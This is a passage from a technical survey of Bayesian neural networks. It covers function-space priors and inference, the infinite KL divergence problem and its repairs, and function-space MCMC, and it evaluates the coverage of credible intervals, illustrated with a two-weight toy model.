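They report better calibration than classical Laplace on a range of regression tasks. The method is also a function-space idea because its target is a forecast, but its curvature term is a log determinant over the weights. In the two-weight model that determinant is zero at the best fit, so the formula needs a damping term to work for singular models.

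## Putting the prior and the inference on functions

All the Gaussian approximations above start from a prior over weights, usually an independent normal distribution for each one. People rarely have beliefs about individual weights and are more likely to know something about the function, for instance that it is smooth, repeats every year, or roughly follows a physical law. A prior over functions lets them state this knowledge directly.

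A prior over weights also affects the function in ways nobody chose. If a and b in the two-weight model have prior standard deviation τ, the slope ab has standard deviation τ². If a network multiplies ten weights in a row, the slope's standard deviation is τ¹⁰, so raising τ from 0.8 to 1.2 raises it from 0.11 to 6.2. In *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019) saw a related problem when they fitted 20 points from y = x³ with mean-field weight posteriors and found that changing the network's size drastically changed the predictions.

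### The wide-network limit

In the 1990s Radford Neal showed that a wide network with one hidden layer has a simple induced prior. Its output is a sum of M independent contributions, one from each hidden unit. If the outgoing weights have variance s²/M, the central limit theorem makes the outputs at any finite set of inputs jointly Gaussian as M grows. The induced prior is then a Gaussian process. Its kernel, which gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs, is

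k(x, x′) = s² E[σ(u · x + c) σ(u · x′ + c)]

where σ is the activation and the average runs over the prior for a unit's incoming weights u and bias c. Later work extended the result to deep networks.

The two-weight model approaches this limit as M grows if it has M units and its output is scaled by 1/√M. The kernel is xx′. The slope's prior variance is 1 at every width, but its prior density at zero is infinite for one unit, 0.71 for two, and tends to the standard normal value of 0.40.

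Bayes' rule has an exact solution for a Gaussian process with Gaussian noise. If X contains the training inputs, K is the matrix of kernel values between them and the noise variance is 1, the function at a new input x′ has posterior mean

k(x′, X) (K + I)⁻¹ y

and a similar formula gives its variance. With 100 observations and a least-squares slope of 1, the wide version of the two-weight model gives a slope of 0.990 with a standard deviation of 0.0995. The calculation involves no weights, so it has no valley to cross and no branches to miss. But the usual method takes time proportional to n³.

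The limit has two further drawbacks. The activation determines the kernel, and Alberts and Bilionis (2026) point out in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels* that someone who wants a particular Gaussian process would therefore have to find an activation to match. Training also leaves the kernel unchanged, so an infinitely wide network of this kind does not learn features from the data.

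A wide network can still be far from the infinite-width limit. Hanin and Jiang (2026), in *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs*, find that how far depends on Ln/M, where L is the number of hidden layers, n the number of observations and M the width. With three layers of 1,000 units, this ratio is 0.3 for 100 observations and 150 for 50,000. To first order in the ratio, the posterior still behaves like a kernel method, but with a kernel that depends on the data. The analysis assumes activations that are almost linear at each layer and fewer observations than input dimensions, so the ratio is only a rough guide for ordinary networks.

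### Variational inference over functions

Sun and colleagues proposed to keep the finite network and replace its prior. Their network has random weights, and these weights induce a distribution q over functions. Training maximises

E_q[log p(D | f)] − KL(q ‖ p)

which is the usual variational objective, except that q and the prior p are now distributions over functions. The prior can be a Gaussian process or any other random function that a computer can sample.

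The KL term is difficult because a function has infinitely many values, so neither distribution has an ordinary density. Sun and colleagues prove that

KL(q ‖ p) = sup KL(q_X ‖ p_X)

where the supremum runs over all finite sets of inputs X, and q_X and p_X are the distributions of the function's values on X. Adding an input to a set can only raise the divergence or leave it the same. In the two-weight model with a prior over straight lines, the set X = {1} already gives the full divergence, since the value at 1 is the slope. The set X = {0} gives zero, because every line passes through the origin.

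No algorithm can try every finite set. Sun and colleagues first used an adversarial search to find the set with the largest divergence, but the network then generalised poorly. The search tended to pick inputs close to the training data, where q differs most from the prior, so nothing made the network follow the prior elsewhere. They instead used random sets that mix training inputs with inputs from the region where they wanted predictions. Because q_X has no known density, they estimated the gradient of its log density from samples.

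If X contains all the training inputs, the objective is a lower bound on log p(D). Including them all is usually impractical for large data sets, and using a smaller X underestimates the KL divergence. Sun and colleagues therefore favour a larger weight on the KL term than the theory gives.

### An infinite divergence

Sun and colleagues mentioned that the divergence might be infinite. Burt and colleagues proved that it is infinite for most Gaussian-process priors people would want to use. The proof covers non-degenerate Gaussian processes, which have a full-rank covariance matrix on arbitrarily large sets of inputs.

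1. Take a network with k weights and choose k + 1 inputs at which the Gaussian process has a full-rank covariance matrix.
2. The network's outputs at these inputs form a point in a space of k + 1 dimensions. As the weights vary, the point traces out a set with at most k dimensions, which has zero volume, like a curve in a plane. (This requires the outputs to change at a bounded rate near each weight setting, as they do with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid units.)
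3. The Gaussian process has an ordinary density in this space, so it gives the zero-volume set probability zero. The network gives it probability one.
4. A KL divergence is infinite if one distribution gives positive probability to an event that the other rules out.

Two inputs are enough to distinguish the two-weight model from a Gaussian process with the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2). At x = 1 and x = 2 the model's outputs are (p, 2p), which always lie on one line in the plane, and the Gaussian process gives this line probability zero.

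Software often adds a small variance ε to each function value to keep the matrix calculations stable, which hides the infinity. Suppose q is the exact Gaussian posterior from the wide limit, with a mean slope of 0.99. At inputs 1 and 2, the divergence is 6.9 for ε = 10⁻⁴, 9.2 for ε = 10⁻⁶ and 11.5 for ε = 10⁻⁸. It grows by about 2.3 each time ε shrinks by another factor of 100, and each additional input adds another term that grows in the same way.

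Since the divergence is infinite for every q, the exact objective cannot rank a good fit above a bad one. Burt and colleagues show that every divergence in a large family has the same problem, and that reversing the order of q and p does not help. They also note that a network with finitely many weights can still approximate a Gaussian process well. The divergence is infinite because the network's outputs lie exactly on a thin set, which would hardly affect its forecasts.

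A prior that puts all its probability on functions the network can compute avoids the problem. The Gaussian process with kernel xx′ is degenerate, since it contains only straight lines, and its divergence from the two-weight model's posterior is finite. But Burt and colleagues prove that the divergence between two ReLU networks with one input and different widths is infinite. Such a network with k hidden units has exactly k kinks with probability one, so networks of different widths have different numbers of kinks. A network with 50 ReLU units therefore cannot approximate the posterior of one with 51 using this objective.

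### Repairs and what they give up

If the prior and q use the same network, the divergence over functions is at most the divergence over weights, which is finite for ordinary Gaussians. Rudner, Chen and colleagues use this bound in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023). They linearise the network around the mean weights, as linearised Laplace does, to get a formula for the divergence. At each training step, they draw several sets of inputs, which they call context points, and use the largest divergence among the sets. They make predictions with the original network rather than the linearised one.

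This approach gives up the freedom to choose any prior over functions, because the prior again comes from weights. Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, object that it is as hard to specify as before. The linearisation can also distort the prior. In the two-weight model with prior means of zero, the derivatives of abx with respect to a and b are both zero at a = b = 0. The linearised prior therefore fixes the slope at zero, whereas the real induced prior gives the slope a variance of 1.

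Cinquin and Bamler keep the Gaussian-process prior but use a regularised KL divergence. They also linearise the network, so that q is a Gaussian process. At M randomly drawn inputs, they add γM to the variance of every function value under both q and the prior, then compute the KL divergence between the resulting Gaussians. This estimate is finite for any γ > 0, and its error shrinks like 1/√M. If the added variance were fixed at ε instead, the divergence would grow without limit as M increased.

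In the two-weight example, γM replaces ε, and the divergence at inputs 1 and 2 is again 6.9 for γM = 10⁻⁴. The part of the divergence that grows as γ shrinks is practically the same for every distribution over slopes, so the objective can still rank them. This may explain why methods that ignored the infinite divergence often gave sensible results. With this repair, however, the objective no longer has the KL guarantee of variational inference, and its optimum depends on γ.

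**Laplace with a functional prior.** The Laplace approximation can use a Gaussian-process prior without any divergence. Choose a set of inputs C, and let f_C be the network's outputs there and K_C the matrix of kernel values. Train the network by minimising the negative log likelihood plus

½ f_Cᵀ K_C⁻¹ f_C

and then use the curvature G + J_Cᵀ K_C⁻¹ J_C, where J_C contains the derivatives of f_C with respect to the weights. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix from the last section.

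For the two-weight model with 100 observations and the same smooth kernel, the estimated slope is 0.961 with C = {1, 2} and 0.914 with C = {1, 2, 3}. The kernel gives every function value a prior standard deviation of 1, so a line that reaches 3 at x = 3 is implausible under the prior. Adding 3 to C therefore moves the estimate towards zero, although the data are the same.

The curvature matrix is exactly zero along the valley direction, because weights that compute the same function have the same likelihood and the same functional prior. The Gaussian over weights therefore has infinite variance in that direction. Linearised forecasts are unaffected, but sampled weights would be useless. The method also describes uncertainty only around one trained network.

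Alberts and Bilionis design the weight prior so that the network's functions resemble draws from a chosen Gaussian process. Their density is proportional to exp(−½⟨f_w, S⁻¹f_w⟩), where f_w is the function with weights w and S is the covariance operator of the process. The inner product is a sum over the eigenfunctions of S, and it is large if f_w contains patterns that are unlikely under the process. Random subsets of eigenfunctions and inputs give an unbiased estimate of its gradient, which a Langevin sampler can use. The computation grows linearly with the number of weights.

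This density needs a further restriction on the weights if the model is singular. In the two-weight model it depends only on ab, so it is constant along each hyperbola ab = c and its integral over the plane is infinite. A sampler therefore has no long-run distribution to converge to. Multiplying by the usual normal prior on a and b makes the integral finite but brings back the spike at zero in the prior over slopes. The kernel also limits the method in practice. Alberts and Bilionis found that computations with the popular squared-exponential kernel became very unstable after roughly 100 eigenfunctions.

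### The choice of input points

Methods that use a finite set of inputs apply the prior only at those inputs. In the two-weight model, a set containing only x = 0 removes the penalty, so q collapses onto the least-squares slope and shows no uncertainty. Any other single input gives the correct answer if the prior is also over straight lines.

Burt and colleagues tested the effect on Bayesian linear regression, where the exact posterior is known and the divergences over weights and functions are equal. In one test they fitted 20 weights to 40 observations and applied the prior at ten inputs. Keeping the ten inputs fixed penalises only the directions in weight space that change the function at those inputs, so the other directions get something close to a maximum-likelihood fit. Drawing new inputs at every step worked better but still overfitted. Estimating gradients from samples, as Sun and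 colleagues do, tended to make the approximation worse.

For images, choosing the inputs means choosing extra data. Rudner and colleagues used a prior with high uncertainty at the context points, which were either random single-colour images or images from a related data set. The related data set was Japanese cursive characters for a classifier of clothing images, and the 100-class photographs of CIFAR-100 for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC for telling familiar from unfamiliar images.

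| Familiar and unfamiliar images | One trained network | Deep ensemble | Single-colour context | Related context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, handwritten digits | 0.870 | 0.892 | 0.962 | 0.998 |
| Clothing, letters in many fonts | 0.749 | 0.832 | 0.950 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10, photographed house numbers | 0.947 | 0.980 | 0.948 | 0.981 |

The last row shows how much the results depend on the context. With single-colour images, the function-space method was no better than ordinary training, and with CIFAR-100 it matched a deep ensemble that had seen no extra images. The result for handwritten digits is less surprising than it looks, because handwritten characters resemble digits. These results are good evidence that a functional prior can make a network uncertain about a kind of input that its designer anticipates, but weaker evidence about inputs that nobody anticipated.

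### Sampling with large steps

Function-space ideas can also speed up MCMC. Pezzetti, Favaro and Peluchetti (2025), in *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks*, start from a change of variables due to Jiri Hron and co-workers. Let Ψ be the matrix of hidden-unit outputs at the training inputs, with the network's width scaling included. With noise variance 1, replace the outgoing weights v by

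φ = Σ^(−1/2) (v − μ), where Σ = (I + ΨᵀΨ)⁻¹ and μ = ΣΨᵀy

For fixed hidden weights, the posterior of v is normal with mean μ and covariance Σ, so φ is exactly standard normal. As the network gets wider, the joint posterior of φ and the hidden weights also approaches a standard normal.

The sampler then uses a proposal that leaves this distribution unchanged. Let θ contain φ and the hidden weights. The preconditioned Crank–Nicolson proposal is

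θ* = √(1 − β²) θ + β × (standard normal noise)

An ordinary random walk omits the square root, so each step makes θ longer on average. With 10,000 weights and β = 0.1, a random-walk step lowers the log density of a standard normal by about 50, so the sampler almost never accepts it. The square root prevents this lengthening at any β.

Pezzetti and colleagues prove that the acceptance probability tends to 1 as the width grows, for any fixed β. The probability depends only on how much the proposal changes the marginal likelihood of the data given the hidden weights, and in a very wide network the proposal hardly changes it. Their printed formula has two signs reversed, but this does not affect the limit. A version that also uses gradients has the same property.

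The two-weight model benefits even with a single hidden unit. Integrating out b leaves a posterior for a alone, proportional to

exp(−a²/2) (1 + na²)^(−1/2) exp(−(n/2)/(1 + na²))

when the least-squares slope is 1. With β close to 1, the sampler proposes an almost fresh value of a from the prior and accepts about 60% of the time at n = 100. Half of the accepted proposals land on the other branch, so the chain changes branch every three or four steps, where small Langevin steps would need about 10²⁴. The barrier in a is still 47 log units high, but the proposal jumps over it.

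Large jumps succeed here because most values of a allow some b that fits the data. In a network whose hidden units must learn specific features, a fresh draw from the prior would almost never contain those features. The theorem applies to very wide networks, whose hidden weights barely move from the prior.

Pezzetti and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer of 512 to 8,192 units on 256 CIFAR-10 images. They ran one chain of a million steps for each setting, with β at 0.2, 0.1 or 0.01. The new sampler's acceptance rate and its number of effectively independent samples per step both rose steadily with width. Langevin proposals generally did worse as the network got wider. At β = 0.01 all the samplers moved so slowly that their samples were highly correlated.

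These measurements support the theorem, but the comparison is little help in choosing the most efficient sampler. All the samplers used the same β, although Langevin dynamics normally needs its own tuning. With one layer and 256 images, Hanin and Jiang's ratio was between 0.03 and 0.5, so the networks were close to the Gaussian-process limit. Pezzetti and colleagues report that in smaller networks the gradient-free sampler did much worse than the gradient-based version, and they present the work as theory rather than a new practical method.

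### When weight-space sampling is already function-space sampling

*On Equivalences between Weight and Function-Space Langevin Dynamics* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) showed that for some models, redundant weights do not slow Langevin sampling of the function. This limits the usual argument for function-space methods, which is that redundant weights make inference hard.

The simplest case is a model whose output is linear in the weights. Weight space then splits into directions that change the function and directions that do not. The gradient of the likelihood lies entirely in the directions that change the function, and with a standard normal prior the two groups move independently. The function therefore follows exactly the path of a Langevin sampler that works on functions, however many directions leave it unchanged. Wang and colleagues extend the result to maps from weights to functions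 that are nonlinear but at least locally one-to-one. They also cover a simplified network, a sum of sine waves with trainable frequencies, whose redundancy comes only from the ordering of the units.

The two-weight model meets none of these conditions, because a whole curve of weights gives the same slope. To first order, one Langevin step of size h changes the slope p = ab by

(h/2)(a² + b²) ℓ′(p) − hp + √(h(a² + b²)) × (standard normal noise)

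where ℓ′ is the derivative of the log likelihood with respect to the slope. The factor a² + b² is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16 at (4, ¼). The slope therefore moves faster at some points of the valley than at others, and no sampler that keeps track of the slope alone can reproduce its path. But the position in the valley changes far more slowly than the slope, so over short stretches the slope behaves almost like a function-space Langevin chain with a constant speed.

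Wang and colleagues also ran simulations on ordinary networks with two or three layers and 20 to 500 hidden units per layer. The distributions of the predictions settled at a similar rate at every width. The problems were one-dimensional and had three to seven observations, so the results are only suggestive about large networks.

This weakens the claim that function-space inference is better because it avoids redundancy, at least for samplers that follow the gradient. Someone who proposes a function-space sampler has to show some other benefit, such as larger jumps. Neither parameter-space nor function-space Langevin samplers cross easily between peaks that correspond to different functions.

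The argument still applies to particle methods, which train a group of networks with a repulsive force meant to keep them from all ending up the same. If the force acts on weights, it can push networks from (1, 1) to (2, ½) and (−1, −1) without making their slopes differ. Wang and colleagues construct a case in which all the networks compute the same function, but the repulsion vanishes because their weights are so far apart. A force that acts on the function values avoids this. Variational inference also needs some correction for redundancy, for the reasons given in the last section. The strongest remaining reason to work with functions is the freedom to choose the prior.

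### Most likely functions and most likely weights

The two-weight model's posterior density over slopes has an infinite spike at zero, far from the slope of 0.99 that the best weights give.

This spike can trap a numerical search. At n = 100, gradient ascent in small steps on the density over slopes reaches a local peak at 0.986 if it starts from a positive slope above about 0.0015. If it starts from any negative slope, both the prior and the likelihood push it up to zero, where it stays. Ordinary training in weight space does not have this trap, because a = b = 0 is a saddle point that a search leaves in almost every direction.

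The location of the peak also depends on how the function is parameterized. If q is the square root of the slope's absolute value, with the slope's sign, then the density of q is the density of the slope multiplied by 2|q|. This factor removes the spike and moves the highest point to a slope of 0.991. The functions, their probabilities and the forecasts do not change.

A Gaussian-process prior on the slope removes the difficulty, because the posterior is normal and its peak is also its mean. In the wide version of the two-weight model, both are 0.990. The choice of coordinates can still move the peak there, but only slightly.

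### Priors from simulators and physics

The most convincing applications use knowledge that is hard to express through weights. Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, turn a crude simulator into a prior. To draw a random function from this prior, they run the simulator with randomly drawn, plausible physical parameters and add a Gaussian process to cover what it leaves out. For a toy race car, the simulator is a bicycle model, which captures steering and throttle but not skidding.

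One approach fits a group of networks with the particle method described above, with repulsion between function values. It uses the gradients of the log likelihood and log prior, together with the repulsive force, to compute how each network's outputs should change at a set of inputs. It then converts this into a change of weights through the network's derivatives with respect to its weights. The method never evaluates a KL divergence, so it does not directly run into the problem of an infinite divergence, but it still depends on the choice of inputs.

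The car had to learn to park in reverse while drifting. Using the same particle method, it needed about half as many attempts with the simulator prior as without it. By the tenth attempt, the real car parked almost perfectly with the simulator prior, but without it the car was still driving away from the target. In another experiment, on data collected in advance, a version with a more accurate simulator as its prior matched the baseline trained on five times as much data.

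The baseline also worked in function space, so these gains come from the content of the prior. They are good evidence that a functional prior can reduce the amount of data needed when a simulator is roughly right. They give no evidence on whether function-space inference beats a good weight-space sampler with the same prior.

A seismic problem allows a more direct comparison with weight priors. *Functional-prior-based approaches to Bayesian PDE-constrained inversion using physics-informed neural networks* (Agata and Okazaki, 2026) estimates the speed of seismic waves along a 1.2 km line from 40 simulated travel times. No wave crossed the stretch between 0.4 and 0.8 km, so the uncertainty there should stay close to that of the prior, a Gaussian process with a standard deviation of 0.1 km/s. A nearly exact solution is available for this problem.

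With independent normal priors on the weights, the standard deviation in the gap stayed below 0.05 km/s when the weights' prior standard deviation was between 0.4 and 0.7. At 0.8 the whole solution diverged. None of the settings tested gave the right answer both in the gap and elsewhere.

Two methods based on the functional prior agreed well with the nearly exact solution. One was the particle method with repulsion between function values. The other adjusted the prior mean and variance of every weight until the network's random functions resembled draws from the Gaussian process, then sampled the weights. The particle method was more accurate overall, but the adjusted weight prior worked with any sampler and needed 16 chains, compared with 128 particles.

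Both methods passed the inputs through random sine and cosine functions, whose frequencies matched the Gaussian process, before the first layer. A plain network could not approximate the process even after its weight prior was adjusted. Agata and Okazaki also gave the network with these functions an ordinary independent normal prior, with a standard deviation chosen by search. Its error was much smaller than without the functions and nearly as small as with the adjusted weight prior. In this problem, much of the benefit of the functional prior came from choosing an architecture that could express it.

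## Testing whether predictive uncertainty can be trusted

Even a sampler that reproduced the function-space posterior exactly could give misleading forecasts, because the prior, noise model or network architecture could be wrong. R-hat cannot detect such errors because it only compares chains with one another. The forecasts therefore need to be tested separately, starting with how often their intervals contain the true value.

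### Contraction and coverage

A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability, but its coverage can differ from 95%. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value when each interval is computed from a new data set generated from the same true function. Statisticians call a procedure honest if its coverage reaches the stated level for every function in a given class.

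Most theorems about Bayesian neural networks concern contraction. A posterior contracts at a rate εₙ if, as the number of observations n grows, nearly all its probability lies within a constant multiple of εₙ of the true function. For functions with d inputs and smoothness β (roughly, β derivatives), no method can guarantee a faster rate than n^(−β/(2β+d)). *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors* (Kong and Kim, 2024) proved that networks with independent normal priors on the weights come close to this rate. Earlier proofs needed priors that set most weights to zero or allow very large ones.

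Contraction limits how wide the posterior is and how far it lies from the truth, but it does not make the width match the error. For example, in the two-weight model y = abx + noise, a cold posterior with temperature T = 0.1 contracts at the same 1/√n rate as the ordinary posterior, but its intervals are about a third as wide. If the true slope is 1, its 95% interval contains the truth only about 46% of the time, however large n is.

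The exact posterior does much better. With 100 observations, its 95% interval covers a true slope of 1 about 94.8% of the time and a true slope of 0 about 98% of the time. Coverage is higher at 0 because the induced prior has a spike there. Averaged over slopes drawn from the prior, coverage is exactly 95%. If we draw a slope from the prior and simulate data from it, the slope's distribution given those data is the posterior, so a 95% posterior interval contains the slope with probability 95%. This holds for any model, prior and sample size, so it can be used to test a sampler directly.

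For regular models, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem also holds for a fixed true parameter. The posterior approaches the normal limit described earlier, where credible intervals coincide with ordinary confidence intervals. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* adds that the two can still differ in finite samples, particularly with an informative prior or a wrong model. The theorem cannot apply to a and b, because their Fisher matrix has no inverse, but it does apply to the slope ab if the true slope is not zero, since the induced prior is smooth there.

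### Why a whole function is harder to cover

A function has infinitely many features to estimate, and a prior can be badly wrong about many of them at once. Suppose one feature has a true value of 1, and we observe it 100 times with noise variance 1. A prior centred at zero with standard deviation 0.1 pulls the estimate halfway to zero. The posterior is centred near 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.07, and its 95% interval almost never contains 1. More data would fix this for a single feature. But if the prior is too smooth for the true function, it shrinks some features too far at every sample size, and these features get finer as the sample grows.

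*Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors* (2011) studies problems where a function is observed indirectly. It finds that the coverage of credible sets goes to zero if the prior is too smooth, and that a prior that is too rough gives intervals that cover the truth more often than stated. For smooth summaries of the function, a Bernstein–von Mises theorem can still hold. In *Nonparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems in Gaussian white noise*, Castillo and Nickl (2012) constructed credible sets for the whole function whose coverage is exactly right in the limit and whose size shrinks at nearly the best rate. Their setting is an idealised regression problem, with priors much simpler than a neural network's.

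*Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks* (2025) cites a 2014 result of Lei and Wasserman that no finite-length prediction interval for a new outcome can guarantee its coverage at each individual input for every possible distribution of the data. Such a guarantee therefore needs some assumption about the true distribution.

### Coverage when only the last layer is Bayesian

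Franssen and Szabó (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks*, proved coverage for the whole function under the following procedure:

1. Split the data in two and train a ReLU network on the first part.
2. Remove the output layer. Each unit in the last hidden layer is now a fixed function of the input.
3. Put independent priors on new output weights and compute their posterior from the second part of the data.
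4. Take the ball around the posterior mean that holds 95% of the posterior probability, with distance measured by the average squared difference between functions, and multiply its radius by an inflation factor.

If its radius is inflated by a constant times log³ n, the ball contains the true function with any chosen probability, for all functions of a given smoothness, once n is large enough. The uninflated radius shrinks at the best possible rate. The assumptions include a known smoothness and noise level, inputs spread uniformly over a cube, a sparse network of prescribed depth and width, and training that comes close to the best fit. At n = 1,000, log³ n is about 330, so the guarantee is only useful as a statement about the limit of large n.

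A further assumption, which matters directly for singular models, is that the functions from step 2 are nearly orthogonal, meaning that none is close to a combination of the others. Franssen and Szabó give an example of what goes wrong otherwise. Adding a layer with a single unit just before the output leaves the network's function unchanged, provided its output is never negative. But step 3 then accounts for uncertainty in one weight instead of dozens, so the same function gets intervals that are far too narrow.

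In the simulations, Franssen and Szabó dropped the sparsity and orthogonality conditions and trained ordinary dense networks. They generated 1,000 data sets at each sample size from two wavy functions of one input. The table gives the share of 95% balls that contained the true function.

| Function and inflation factor | n = 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
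| First, √(log n) | 89.3% | 89.6% | 84.8% | 92.8% |
| First, log n | 95.1% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Second, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Second, √(log n) | 83.4% | 69.3% | 73.6% | 0.3% |
| Second, log n | 93.4% | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |

The 0.3% arose because, at 50,000 observations, the typical distance between the posterior mean and the second function was 3.8 times the radius of the ball, which exceeds √(log n) ≈ 3.3. At 1,000 observations the ratio was 2.4, so the intervals became more overconfident as data accumulated. A plausible cause is that the posterior treats the learned hidden layers as certain, so its spread leaves out any error in them.

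Inflating the balls by log n avoids this failure but makes coverage too high, at nearly 100%. For either function, no single inflation factor in the table gives about 95% coverage at every sample size.

### Coverage from the spread of the weights

*The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA* (Bieringer, Kasieczka and colleagues, 2023) treats all the weights as uncertain. Its sampler makes Langevin proposals and runs the accept-or-reject test on a random subset of the data. Without a correction, using a subset changes the sampler's long-run distribution, which then contracts as if the data set were only as large as the subset. Bieringer and colleagues add a term to the test that depends on the number of observations in the subset, and prove that the new long-run distribution contracts at a rate set by the full sample size.

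Their theorem proves coverage only for a credible ball whose radius comes from the spread of the weights. For the more natural ball, whose radius comes from the spread of the functions, they prove only that it is small. To get the radius of the weight-based ball, they take the distance from a fixed centre within which 95% of the weight posterior lies, then multiply it by a constant Δ and a factor that grows with log n. The constant Δ is such that two weight settings a distance D apart compute functions at most ΔD apart. They need the weight-based ball because nearby functions can have distant weights, and they call coverage in function space a longstanding open problem.

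The two-weight model shows how wide this interval can be. Suppose a and b have uniform priors between −3 and 3, and the true slope is 1. The constant Δ is 3√2, or about 4.2. Even with unlimited data, the weights stay spread along both branches of ab = 1, and 95% of them lie within 2.9 of the origin. The radius is therefore about 12 before the logarithmic factor. The model's slope can only lie between −9 and 9, so the interval always contains the true slope but doesn't rule out any other possible slope.

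For networks with one hidden layer, the coverage theorem holds if the width grows at the right rate with n and the weights stay within fixed bounds. For deeper networks, Bieringer and colleagues prove only contraction. They add that a version that adapts to unknown smoothness cannot have honest coverage without further conditions on the function.

In one simulation, a network with 10,401 weights learned a function of one input from 10,000 observations. Every 99.5% credible ball contained the true function. With subsets of 10% of the data, the average radius was 0.0135 for the uncorrected sampler and 0.0077 for the corrected one, compared with 0.0014 for a test on the full data.

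This result is weak evidence about coverage. Each figure comes from ten chains, and a method with a true coverage of 75% would score ten out of ten about 6% of the time. With 20 samples per chain, the 99.5% radius is essentially the largest distance observed. The temperature is a bigger problem because the full-data sampler's target distribution corresponds to a noise standard deviation of 0.71, when the data's was 0.02. Its intervals should therefore be much too wide.

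### Summaries of the function

Coverage is easier to prove for a summary such as the function's average over the training inputs. The mean of 10,000 outcomes with noise variance 1 estimates this average to within about 0.01, whatever the function's shape. Estimating the whole function takes far more data, because errors at different inputs no longer cancel.

Wang and Ročková (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning*, proved Bernstein–von Mises theorems for this average and for the average of the squared function. They assume fixed inputs, normal noise of known variance, a smooth true function, and deep ReLU networks whose prior switches off most connections below the output layer. In large samples, the posterior for each summary is then approximately normal around an efficient estimate, and its credible intervals have the right coverage, even though the weights remain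 non-identifiable.

*Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks* (Liu, 2019) proves a similar theorem for the importance of an input, defined as the average squared derivative of the function with respect to that input. The theorem assumes that the true function lies in the network class, that the noise level is known, and that the network's width grows more slowly than √n. Importance is positive in every posterior sample because it is an average of squares, so Liu subtracts an estimate of the resulting bias. Without this correction, the interval for an irrelevant input would never contain the true value of zero.

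The corrected theorem gives no usable interval width for irrelevant inputs, the case that matters most for variable selection. Its limiting variance is proportional to a term that vanishes when an input has no effect, so the normal distribution collapses to a point. In simulations using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks with 50 units per layer and 100 to 2,000 observations, Liu found that the posterior's spread and shape approached the predicted normal distribution. This supports the theorem indirectly, but Liu did not measure how often the intervals contained the true value.

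### Measuring coverage in practice

Measuring coverage directly requires a known true function and repeated data sets. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) describes a usable protocol that generates 50 data sets, computes credible bands at 100 input points from each, and records the coverage and average width. With 50 data sets, the coverage at one input has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which falls to 0.7 with 1,000 data sets.

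The protocol separates two kinds of coverage. Pointwise coverage is the share of bands that contain the true function at each input, averaged over the inputs. Simultaneous coverage is the share of bands that contain the true function at all 100 points. If the errors at the 100 points were independent, bands with perfect 95% pointwise coverage would contain the true function at every point only 0.6% of the time.

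Interval width matters because a very wide interval will usually contain the true value. In the two-weight model with 100 observations, the sampled Laplace interval would contain a true slope of 1 nearly every time, but it would also contain zero.

Analysts with real data do not know the true function, so they usually count how many held-out outcomes fall inside the forecast intervals. This count is a good check of the noise model but a poor check of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a method reports the least-squares slope from 100 observations as if it were certain. At x = 1, its 95% intervals still cover 94.9% of new outcomes, because the error in the slope adds only 0.01 to the noise variance of 1.

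### Inputs that never varied in training

Coverage at familiar inputs does not carry over to new ones. Add a second input to the two-weight model:

y = abx₁ + cx₂ + noise

If x₂ was 0 in every training example, the likelihood does not depend on c, so the posterior for c is the same as its standard normal prior, however many observations there are. This has no effect on the forecasts while x₂ stays at 0. If x₂ is 3 at test time, the term cx₂ has a standard deviation of 3. With 100 observations and x₁ = 1, the forecast's total standard deviation rises from 1.0 to 3.2.

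Changing c alters the function wherever x₂ is not 0, unlike moving along the hyperbola ab = 1. An analyst who discards c as a redundant weight would therefore omit some of the uncertainty about the function.

Ordinary training with a weight penalty sets c to 0 and ignores x₂. The table compares the two forecasts at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 by the average log density they give to the outcome.

| True value of c | Ordinary training, c = 0 | Bayesian average |
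|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.42 | −2.12 |
| 1 | −5.92 | −2.57 |

Bayesian averaging loses a little if the new input is irrelevant and gains a lot if it matters. It neither gains nor loses when |c| is about 0.41. If x₂ is a camera pixel that was always dark in training and now flickers, the true c is close to 0, and the Bayesian forecast is needlessly vague.

Inside a network, the damage can also affect the average prediction. With x₁ = 1, a hidden unit ReLU(x₁ + cx₂) outputs 1 when x₂ = 0, but at x₂ = 3 its average output over the posterior is 1.76, even though c averages zero. A hundred inputs like x₂, each equal to 0.5 at test time, add a standard deviation of 5 to the unit's total input.

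Pavel Izmailov and co-workers identified this problem in a 2021 paper on the dangers of Bayesian model averaging under covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the inputs. They found that Bayesian networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo could do worse than ordinary trained networks on corrupted images. They traced this to linear relations that the training inputs always satisfy, the simplest being an input that is always zero. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training, for example, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. They proposed a first-layer prior with little variance in directions where the training inputs do not vary. In the example above, this prior makes c close to 0, which helps in the first row of the table and hurts in the second.

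*Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed the mechanism by deriving the same effect in a simpler setting, the linearised Laplace approximation. If the derivatives of the output at a test input are orthogonal to those at all the training inputs, the variance of the prediction there equals its prior variance. In the simulation by Bieringer and colleagues, the training inputs left a gap between −0.2 and 0.2, and the sampled functions spread out there, as they should. Neither result shows that the spread is the right size. Bieringer and colleagues measured coverage only at inputs from the same intervals as the training data.

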